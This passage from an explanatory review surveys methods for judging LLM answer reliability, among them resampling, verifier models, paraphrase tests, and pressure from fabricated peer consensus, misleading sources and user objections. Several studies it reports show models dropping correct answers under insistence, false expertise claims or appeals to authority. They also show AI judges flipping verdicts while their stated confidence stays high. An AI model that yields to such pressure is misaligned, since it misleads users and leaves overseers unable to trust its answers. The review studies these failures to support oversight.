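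Drawing more samples would not expose errors in the majority answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives each possible answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement found when the majority was wrong. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, extra samples make a wrong majority more likely.

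The same simulation reproduced only 59% to 78% of the agreement in GPT-4.1's wrong answers to questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. Those samples came from Ding's participants, and letting the rates vary between runs was enough to explain the rest. Different prompts may have caused some of that variation, although the analysis cannot confirm this. Resampling a question with its options in a fixed order also hides any instability caused by the order. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was the same option in every order on only 56% of them.

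Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes the pattern of errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. The models answered every question in five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match:

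collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples match and the other two are each unique, the index is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Self-consistency still ranked right answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.96, though it did slightly better with reasoning off. Someone overseeing a reasoning model can therefore expect fewer errors, but the model is more likely to repeat a wrong answer when it tries again.

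Guessing explains part of the contrast with GPQA. Althoubi calculated that about half of Gemma 3 12B's right answers on GPQA were probably lucky guesses. No measure based on the model's own output can distinguish these from wrong guesses, so any such measure could reach an AUROC of at most 0.735. Self-consistency reached 0.605. Weighting the votes by signals such as token probability or answer length did not reliably beat a plain majority on any of the eight models tested. Those signals did not include stated confidence, so this result does not contradict the gain for GPT-4.1 nano described earlier.

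### Checking the answer with a second model

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to pass the question and the answer to a second model, the verifier. One probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer, another reads those of the verifier, and a weighted average combines their scores:

score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the verifier

The researchers chose the weight λ on separate validation data. They had noticed that models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

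Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes had trained on the same set of questions and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they had trained on a different one. Some of this improvement may come from using a more knowledgeable model. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, the best weight was λ = 1, which leaves out the original model's activations. Even 3-billion-parameter verifiers helped, though, and a verifier from another family did better than one of the same size from the same family. The method needs answers already marked right or wrong for training, but afterwards the verifier reads each answer only once.

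Other methods skip the training step. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under a second model. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this separated right from wrong answers better than the original model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to the entropy within one model. The combination generally outperformed methods based on self-consistency alone, but it can miss errors when the models share training data or biases.

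How often models share errors depends on how researchers count them. The 9.6% figure covers all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right. Ding looked only at GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 such questions, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. By chance, they would have matched on about 27% to 38% of these questions. The result for Opus was not statistically significant. In a study of more than 350 language models, cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. A second model is therefore most useful when it disagrees. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions that Ding compared across providers.

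## Rewording the question

Resampling repeats the same question, so it cannot show whether an answer depends on the question's wording. A model might give the same year in thirty samples, then give a different year when someone rephrases the question. A paraphrase test checks for this by rewording the question without changing its meaning.

### Building a paraphrase test

Researchers usually have a language model write the rewordings. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses a separate instruction for each kind of change, such as switching from active to passive voice, shortening the question, or making the expected type of answer clear near the start.

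The next step is to check that the rewording kept the meaning, because a model should change its answer if the correct answer has changed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words, and it found only five failures. Failures occur when a change damages a critical phrase such as "greater than". In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a stricter filter. Two judge models checked each rewording for equivalent meaning, unchanged constraints, natural English and a real difference in wording. The researchers kept a rewording only if both judges approved every point, which removed 23 of 285.

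Finally, the tester asks each version several times, since an answer that changes after a rewording might have changed even with the same wording. Suppose a model first answers 1869 to the question below, and the tester then asks each of five versions ten times. The counts are invented.

| Wording | Runs that gave 1869 |
|---|---|
| In which year did the Suez Canal open? (original) | 9 of 10 |
| What year did the Suez Canal open? | 10 of 10 |
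| The Suez Canal opened in which year? | 9 of 10 |
| The opening of the Suez Canal took place in which year? | 9 of 10 |
| Name the year of the Suez Canal's opening. | 3 of 10 |

The flip rate under rewording is

flip rate = reworded runs with a different answer / all reworded runs = 9/40 = 0.225

Repeating the original wording gives a flip rate of 0.1, so some of the 0.225 would probably have occurred without any rewording. To separate the two causes, let pⱼ be the share of runs of wording j that gave 1869, and let p be the average of these shares, here 0.8. The variance then splits into two parts:

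p(1 − p) = average of (pⱼ − p)² + average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The first part comes from wording and the second from sampling. In the example, wording contributes 0.064 of the total 0.16 and sampling contributes 0.096, so wording accounts for 40% of the variation. Chance slightly inflates that share because ten runs give only a rough estimate of each pⱼ, which adds about 0.009 to the wording part. But chance is a poor explanation for the last version's low score. If all five versions had a true rate of 80%, at least one would score 3 or lower less than 0.5% of the time.

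With only one run per version, the tester could not calculate this split, and every change would look like an effect of wording. An older measure, the variation ratio, doesn't separate the causes either. It is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, so the ratio is 0.2 in the example whatever caused the changes. *POSIX* (2024) describes earlier work that applied it to a model's responses to several versions of a prompt.

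### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied 15 kinds of change to six sets of multiple-choice questions. The changes fall into four groups:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- **Padding:** spaces, quotation marks or new lines at both ends of the prompt.
- **Added text:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
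- **Paraphrases:** GPT-4o replaced words, changed the sentence structure or reworded the question freely.

The table shows how far average accuracy fell, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in each group.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
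| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer Anthropic models, answered 78.6% of the original questions correctly and between 78.3% and 78.7% of the paraphrased ones. Typos lowered its accuracy to 74.4% and random extra spaces to 72.2%. The typo setting was severe, with a 50% chance of altering each word. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it got more questions right, but typos, extra spaces and missing words still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without reasoning.

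GPT-5 was the only one of these models to lose much accuracy on paraphrases. It ran with minimal reasoning, and its loss varied so much between the six question sets that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The other models' losses may be small partly because a language model wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues note that a language model may standardize the wording and make a question easier, so its paraphrases may underestimate the effect of wording differences between human users.

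To compare brittleness with task difficulty, they marked each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong and split the variance of the marks:

total variance = variance of the average mark between questions + average variance of the marks within a question

The first part reflects difficulty, and is large when a model gets some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. The second part comes from questions the model gets right in some versions and wrong in others. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance. It was roughly half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, changes within questions made up more than half of the variance. On the other four sets (TruthfulQA, ARC school science, MathQA and LogiQA), difficulty accounted for most of it.

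These scores are upper limits on the effect of the changes, since each version ran only once and random variation counts as brittleness. They also miss any change from one wrong answer to another. Because the score is a share of the total variation in marks, it depends on how difficult the questions are for the model. Suppose a model is right half the time on 10% of the questions. If it always gets the other 90% right, its brittleness score is 53%. If it instead always gets 50% of all the questions right and 40% wrong, the score is only 10%, although just as many marks change. Romanou and colleagues interpret the high scores on MMLU and GPQA similarly. In their view, many models have reached about the same level on the content, so sensitivity to the form of the prompt accounts for more of the remaining variation.

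On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 37% to 1%. Some of this drop had little to do with understanding the question, because the tested models often copied broken words into their code, which then failed to run.

### Small open models and easy questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using 500 examples from each and five versions of every prompt. The versions varied the phrasing, the order of the instructions, the framing or the output format, or added three examples to the prompt. For ten instruction-tuned models, they calculated the spread, meaning the accuracy under the best version minus the accuracy under the worst, excluding the version that changed the output format.

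Model size did not reliably predict the spread on any benchmark. On SST-2, where models judge whether a film review is positive or negative, Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8 points and the larger Mistral 7B had a spread of 50. Across the benchmarks, the correlations between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47. None was statistically significant, but with ten models, a correlation had to be above about 0.65 to reach significance.

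Karmakar and Chatterjee left out the change of format because it exposed a fault in their scoring. The reformatted version asked models to reason before answering, but the scorer checked only the first character of each reply, so it marked replies that began with a word such as "Let" as wrong. Average accuracy across five models on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Rescoring the same replies in two other ways recovered 94% and 103% of the loss.

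A similar fault may affect some of the remaining spreads. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, had a spread of 92 points on SST-2, so its accuracy under the worst version was at most 8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so most of those replies probably contained no answer the scorer could read.

Much stronger models also fail to answer consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people find easy. The prompts form 136 families, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variations in a family, they averaged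 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

Accuracy could fall this far even if the variations made no difference. A model that gets each try right 97% of the time, independently, will get four in a row right 89% of the time and eight in a row 78% of the time. The combined score is useful to someone who needs every answer to be right, but it doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling. A variation with different objects is a new question, not a paraphrase. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so much of the unreliability came from reading images. Kelly and colleagues chose only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

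### Evidence that wording matters less

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The conventional method scores multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Hua and colleagues compared this with having a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each written reply and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

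Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

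Human raters then marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions the mark was the same every time, which Hua and colleagues take as further evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA, this happened on 48% of the questions. The average flip rate could be much lower than 27%, because a question counts even if only one template deviates. If exactly one of the twelve deviated on each of those questions, the flip rate would be about 2%.

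Li and colleagues studied choices that have no officially correct answer. One prompt asks whether to bring a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. They measured how often models chose the person or animal in situations where it faced little risk. Four models answered 262 vetted paraphrases four times each. Compared with the original prompts, the rate changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

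Some of the confidence intervals are wide enough to include large effects. For Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured choices instead of text, the interval runs from −22 to +10 points. Li and colleagues caution that their result does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording.

GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once in four runs on 105 of the 262 prompts before rewording and on 105 after, but these may not be the same prompts. Even when the wording stayed the same, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each made both choices within four runs on 35% to 38% of the original 285 prompts. A measure of how often rewording flips a choice would have to subtract this variation.

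### What the studies measure differently

Some of these measures follow each question from one version to the next, while others compare only totals, in which opposite flips cancel out.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Can opposite flips cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos, padding, added text, paraphrases | Fall in accuracy | Yes |
| | | Share of variance within questions | No |
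| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Phrasing, order, examples, framing | Best minus worst accuracy | Yes |
| Kelly and colleagues | Wording, objects, layout, repeated runs | Share of families answered correctly throughout | No |
| Hua and colleagues | Instructions, answer format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Yes |
| | | Share of questions with a constant mark | No |
| Li and colleagues | The whole prompt | Overall rate of one choice | Yes |

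The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Romanou and colleagues also found that fluent paraphrases barely change average accuracy for most models, and the marks that Hua and colleagues collected also show individual answers changing. Someone comparing models on a benchmark can mostly rely on the averages if the scoring is sound, but an overseer who has to act on one answer needs a measure of how answers to individual questions change, and those measures show more instability.

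Scoring probably explains some of the remaining difference. For multiple-choice questions, Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the chosen letter in a marked field and scored only that field. This avoids the problem with comparing probabilities, but a reply with an empty or missing field would still count as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 11% when the prompts included worked examples and began and ended with quotation marks. Guessing would give roughly 20% to 25%, so many of its replies probably contained no readable answer. That is a failure for software that needs a fixed format, but it doesn't show that the model's choice of option changed.

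### Paraphrase agreement as a confidence score

An overseer can turn the results of a paraphrase test into a confidence score by taking the share of reworded runs that match the original answer:

paraphrase agreement = 1 − flip rate

The Suez Canal answer scores 0.775, compared with 0.9 for repeats of the original wording. An overseer can compute the score from the text of the answers alone, grouping them by meaning as in semantic entropy. With ten queries, the overseer can ask ten wordings once each instead of one wording ten times. The answers can then reveal instability from both wording and sampling, although the score won't show which one caused a flip.

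Asking the model which wordings will cause trouble is unlikely to replace testing them. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task of predicting how well a model will answer different versions of a prompt. It reports that models can write these versions but cannot judge which ones will work best.

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), an early study of paraphrases and confidence, tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. The researchers generated ten paraphrases of each question or statement and kept an average of eight after removing repeats and those that changed the meaning. Existing confidence scores often changed across these paraphrases. The study's consistency score compared ten sampled answers to a single wording, so it measured agreement across repeated samples, not across paraphrases.

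How well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how many wrong answers stay the same when the question is reworded. For the invented table of four cases in the opening section, a score that only distinguished stable from unstable answers would have an AUROC of 0.69.

Hua and colleagues did not calculate an AUROC, but their results show why a measure of stability cannot replace one. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 was right about 90% of the time, and its mark stayed the same across all templates on 86% of the sampled questions. Those two figures don't determine how well stability separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC would be about 0.98 if every error fell on a question whose mark changed, but about 0.5 if most errors were stable.

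The variance split from Brittlebench roughly shows where agreement could help. If all the variance lay between questions, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong. Agreement could then detect an error only if the model gave different wrong answers to different wordings. TruthfulQA is closer to this extreme than MMLU or GPQA, and semantic entropy also did poorly on it. Rewording may therefore miss many of the errors that resampling misses, especially common misconceptions. It improves on resampling mainly when the model reliably gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to another.

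## Pushback, misleading context and related facts

Users who doubt an answer often object to it, quote a source or mention that someone else gave a different answer. These additions become part of the model's context. Resampling cannot show whether the model would keep its answer after such additions, because every sample starts from the same input and therefore the same logits.

Two answers can each stay the same across thirty samples yet differ greatly in how well they withstand misleading context. Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, and the right answer leads by a logit margin of 5 on the first question and 9 on the second. At a temperature of 1, the model answers the first question correctly in 99.3% of samples, so thirty samples will all be right about 82% of the time. On the second question, all thirty will almost always be right. If a misleading passage shifts both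 margins by 6 towards the wrong answer, the model will be right 27% of the time on the first question and 95% on the second.

### Thirty right answers and a false consensus

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested for fragile confidence using 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, had answered correctly in all 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7. Adding interfering text lowered accuracy from 100% to 33.8%.

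The interference, described in an appendix, consisted of answers from several invented AI agents, which the model read before giving its own. The agents all confidently gave the same plausible wrong answer. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

The drop is much larger than any average in the paper's main experiments. In those, when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, the same model was 62% accurate on its more fragile facts and 81% accurate on its more robust ones. Accuracy on the facts in between would presumably fall between these figures, which suggests an overall accuracy of about 70%. The paper does not explain the gap or give the number of peers in the first experiment, so the 33.8% is best read as the result of one harsh script. It does show that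 a model can give thirty right answers in a row and still yield to a false consensus.

### Scoring a fact by its neighbours

Xu and colleagues propose that a model's correct answer is harder to change when the model also gets related facts right. In one of their cases, a model answered Belfast in every sample when asked which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railway started from, but answered "no" when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County. When given text stating that verified records placed a different town, Burnham Junction, in the county, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

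Their score, called Neighbor-Consistency Belief, starts from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the model is in one of two states with respect to a fact. In the structured state it knows the fact and its neighbours together, and in the unstructured state it has memorized the fact alone. If it answers the target question and all the neighbouring questions correctly, then

odds of structured = prior odds × P(all right | structured) / P(all right | unstructured)

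The researchers assume that a model in either state answers the target question equally well, so the target drops out of the ratio. They also assume that in the structured state the answers to the neighbours are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of eight neighbours right 95% of the time in the structured state and 50% in the unstructured one, the ratio is 0.95⁸ / 0.5⁸, or about 170.

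Nobody can observe the two states directly, so the score uses measured success rates instead. It takes the geometric mean over the m neighbours, which keeps facts with many neighbours from scoring lower just because there are more numbers to multiply:

score = success rate on the target × (product of success rates on the neighbours)^(1/m)

Suppose a model gets the target right in 30 of 30 samples and its four neighbours right in 10, 9, 8 and 2 of 10. The product of the neighbour rates is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.62. The ordinary average of the four rates would be 0.73, because the weak neighbour lowers an ordinary average less than it lowers a geometric mean. If the model had missed that neighbour every time, the score would be 0, whatever its results on the other three.

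The root also discards some of the evidence in the derivation. Eight correctly answered neighbours would favour the structured state far more than two would, but both cases give a score of 1. The score can rank facts, but it is not the probability that a fact is structured.

### Testing the score with peers and sources

The dataset has 2,000 questions whose answers do not change, 500 each from science, arts and culture, social sciences and sports. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the neighbouring questions. Some ask whether the correct answer has a certain attribute, some ask about a consequence of it, and some ask the model to pick it out from similar options. Another model run had to answer each neighbouring question without seeing the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked it with web searches, and at least two of three human experts had to approve it. Each original question has about eight neighbours.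 Because the first two kinds are yes-or-no questions, a model can get some neighbours right by guessing.

For every target, the researchers also chose a plausible wrong answer, such as Leibniz for a question about Newton. They then applied two kinds of pressure:

- **Peers:** other AI agents either gave the wrong answer outright or discussed true facts about it, such as facts about Leibniz.
- **Sources:** a text either attributed facts about the right answer to the wrong one, or presented true facts about the wrong one. The supposed source ranged from a conspiracy forum to the journal *Nature*.

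Xu and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every sample, ranked them by score, and compared the bottom 35% with the top 35%. The table shows the percentage by which accuracy fell after one item of interference, with the bottom group first in each cell and the top group second. Accuracy started at or just below 100%, so these figures are nearly equal to the drops in percentage points.

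| Model | Pressure | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Peers | 25.7 / 16.0 | 31.6 / 20.4 | 23.0 / 15.0 |
| | Sources | 20.5 / 12.8 | 25.9 / 16.3 | 20.9 / 15.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | Peers | 28.8 / 17.6 | 27.7 / 19.1 | 16.0 / 9.6 |
| | Sources | 24.3 / 14.6 | 40.4 / 33.9 | 15.4 / 9.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Peers | 28.3 / 18.7 | 33.0 / 23.6 | 17.9 / 12.4 |
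| | Sources | 19.3 / 11.8 | 22.6 / 21.9 | 14.5 / 10.2 |

The bottom group lost more accuracy than the top group in every row. The top group still lost between 12% and 19% when answering directly, so a high score gave only partial protection. The gap between the groups persisted in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size.

Asking the model to reason step by step made most of the losses larger, especially for Qwen3 with misleading sources. The reason may be that the model builds its reasoning on the false text, but the experiment did not test this. Reflection, in which the model reconsiders its first reply in a second turn, worked better, reducing the losses for Qwen3 and OLMo 2 under both kinds of pressure. For Qwen2.5, it reduced the losses from peer pressure only slightly and made those from misleading sources slightly larger. A version of Qwen3 trained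 to reason before every answer lost 22.6% and 11.3% under peer pressure, and reflection cut these losses to 15.4% and 6.2%.

Accuracy here counts only replies that contain an answer, so a model would not lose accuracy by declining to answer after reading the interference. The reasoning version of Qwen3 declined more often on low-scoring facts. When five peers gave wrong answers, a single peer who gave the right one helped noticeably, wherever that peer appeared in the list.

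The high-scoring facts were also better known and easier. On a scale from 1 to 10, their median popularity was about 7, compared with about 4 for the low-scoring ones. The score may therefore partly measure how often a fact appeared in the training data. Comparing facts of equal popularity would show whether the neighbours add anything.

The main obstacle for an overseer is that the score requires the correct answers to the target question and all its neighbours, and someone who already knew the target answer would not need to ask the model. An overseer could instead build neighbouring questions from the model's own answer and look for contradictions, as in the Belfast case, but a model's false beliefs can be consistent with one another. The experiments don't show how often that happens, because they include only answers that were initially right. They support using the score to predict which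 right answers will change, but not to identify wrong answers.

### Repeating a wrong answer

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) tests for missing knowledge by repeating a wrong answer in the prompt, rather than by using neighbouring facts. The researchers state that the wrong answer is one answer to the question, repeat that statement many times, and track the probability of the right answer. A model asked for the capital of the United Kingdom may still favour "London" after many repetitions of "Paris". On facts that the model has barely learned, a few repetitions can be enough to make the wrong answer more probable than the right one. The researchers explain this as a competition between associations stored in the weights and a tendency to copy from the context, which prevails when the stored association is weak.

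The same idea leads to a measure that does not need the right answer. Some questions have several valid answers, so a model can vary its answers without lacking any knowledge. If two people independently name a city on the Danube, the first person's choice should not affect the second's. A model that knew the full range of valid answers would behave the same way when told one of them. If seeing one answer changes the distribution of the next, the model's distribution must differ from the true one. Mutual information measures this dependence:

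I = Σ Q(a, b) × ln [Q(a, b) / (Q(a) × Q(b))]

Here Q(a, b) is the probability that the model answers a first and then b after seeing a, Q(a) is the overall probability that the first answer is a, and Q(b) is the overall probability that the second is b. If the true answers are independent, I is a lower limit on how far the model's distribution is from the true distribution.

For example, if a model splits evenly between Vienna and Budapest, and still does after seeing either answer, I is 0. If it splits evenly between two dates for a battle, but repeats whichever date it has just seen 90% of the time, I is 0.37. The entropy of the first answer is 0.69 in both cases, so resampling alone would make the two questions look equally uncertain.

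Low mutual information is weaker evidence than high mutual information, because a model that always gives the same false answer, whatever it has just read, also scores 0. The test can detect guesses and weakly held answers, but like resampling, it misses firmly learned errors.

### Objections without evidence

A user can also pressure a model without offering another answer. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. After each answer, the researchers replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations and with no further information. The table gives the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right, calculated from the paper's counts.

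| Model | Right to wrong, "Are you sure?" | Wrong to right, "Are you sure?" | Right to wrong, "You are wrong!" | Wrong to right, "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Newer models have since replaced the three commercial ones, but the contrast between those three is still informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its right answers when the user asked whether it was sure, but lost most of them when the user said it was wrong. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. An overseer who tested either model with only one of the two phrases could have badly misjudged it.

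These counts leave out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, so nobody can calculate from them how much more often wrong answers changed than right ones. An overseer would need to know this before treating a change as a sign of error.

Saadat and Nemzer give each model a robustness score. A question earns two points if the answers before and after the challenge are both right, one if only one is right and none if both are wrong. After rescaling, the score equals the average of the accuracy before and after the challenge. GPT-5.2 fell from 66.5% to 33.5% after "Are you sure?", so its score is 50. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in this average, as they do in the accuracy totals of paraphrase tests.

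Their measure of stated confidence adds a model's stated percentage to its score for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points and appeared well calibrated. But it had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so stating 100% every time would have earned it 13,800. The results therefore cannot show whether the model was more confident in answers that would survive a challenge than in those that would not.

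*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) comes closer to that question by studying AI judges, which are models that evaluate other models' responses. The judges stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every evaluation, but appeals to authority reversed 74% of their verdicts. The paper concludes that stated confidence cannot identify unreliable verdicts. The narrow range alone does not prove this, because verdicts at 75 might still flip more often than verdicts at 95. Confidence did fall in 95% of the reversals under appeals to authority, but the average decrease was only about 7 points. In another test, the explanations before and after a reversal had little in common, with an average overlap of 0.23. Someone who saw only the final verdict would see a new argument for it and fairly high confidence.

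Longer conversations need a measure that takes account of when an answer changes. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, score each round 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then give later rounds less weight:

score = s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …

Because γ is below one half, an early failure lowers the score by more than all the later rounds can add. With γ = 0.4 and four rounds, a model that is right only in the first round scores 1, and one that is wrong only in the first round scores 0.62. This weighting suits a user who will act on the first reply, but it would undervalue a model that quickly corrects itself in a long conversation.

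### The climate report

UNESCO and University College London presented *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages, according to a UN News article on allAfrica (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. Repeated challenges then lowered accuracy across 15 models by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026).

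Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that all 15 models gave up a significant share of their right answers when challenged, mostly at the first objection. The challenges were disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and an argument from made-up evidence. The report names only two of the models and gives no results by model, so readers cannot tell whether a few weak models account for much of the loss.

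Illingworth then tried the same three kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using three false claims about climate change. None changed its answer at the first objection in any of the 27 conversations. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT, used without an account, stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them with a user who claimed to be a climate scientist. Three claims are too few to contradict the larger study, and dropping an objection is a milder failure than endorsing a falsehood. Still, the contrast is a reason not to apply the average for 15 models to any particular product.

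### What happens after a model accepts a false answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) followed conversations past the point where the model changed its answer. They started with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in two wordings. Over four turns, a simulated user then proposed a plausible wrong answer, in turn contradicting the model, asserting the wrong answer confidently, insisting on it, and appealing to authority. The researchers recorded a collapse when the model explicitly adopted that wrong answer. They later repeated the test on 300 questions that had passed a human check.

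| Model | Eligible questions | Collapse | Collapse in the checked rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 93.3% |

The larger Qwen models answered more questions correctly and kept more of their correct answers. The trend also held on the 78 questions that all three Qwen models had answered correctly, so differences in the questions each model faced don't fully explain it. Greater accuracy doesn't always come with greater stability, however. The larger Llama model answered more than three times as many questions correctly as the smaller one but collapsed just as often. All of these models are small, and the researchers ran compressed versions, with reasoning turned off for the Qwen models, so the rates are not estimates for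 frontier systems.

The rates also depend on how the objection is worded. Dutta and colleagues had two people write 12 other single-turn objections. On average, these produced collapse rates lower than the standard objection did, by 13 points for Qwen 3.5 4B and 22 points for Llama 3.2 3B. For the Qwen model, individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard objection to 8 points above it. Spreading the same cues over several turns, instead of placing them all in the last one, raised false adoption by 27 points for Qwen 3.5 4B, but the difference was not statistically reliable for the other two models tested.

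A model can still hold a fact after a collapse, since its weights stay the same. To find out what sustains the error, the researchers took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer and asked the original question again. With the full conversation in the context, the model was right 16 times. With only the question and a neutral acknowledgement left, it was right 42 times. The same comparison showed no statistically reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, for example, adopted the false answer in 62 of 67 conversations but gave the right one in all 62 when asked again. Judged by its collapse rate alone, it would look almost as unreliable as Llama.

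### When an answer should change

Every measure so far in this section treats a change from right to wrong as a failure. But an objection, unlike a rewording, can contain evidence about the answer. A model that never changed its answer would be stable, but users couldn't correct it when it was wrong.

Bayes' theorem gives a standard for how much an objection should matter:

odds of being right after an objection = odds before × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

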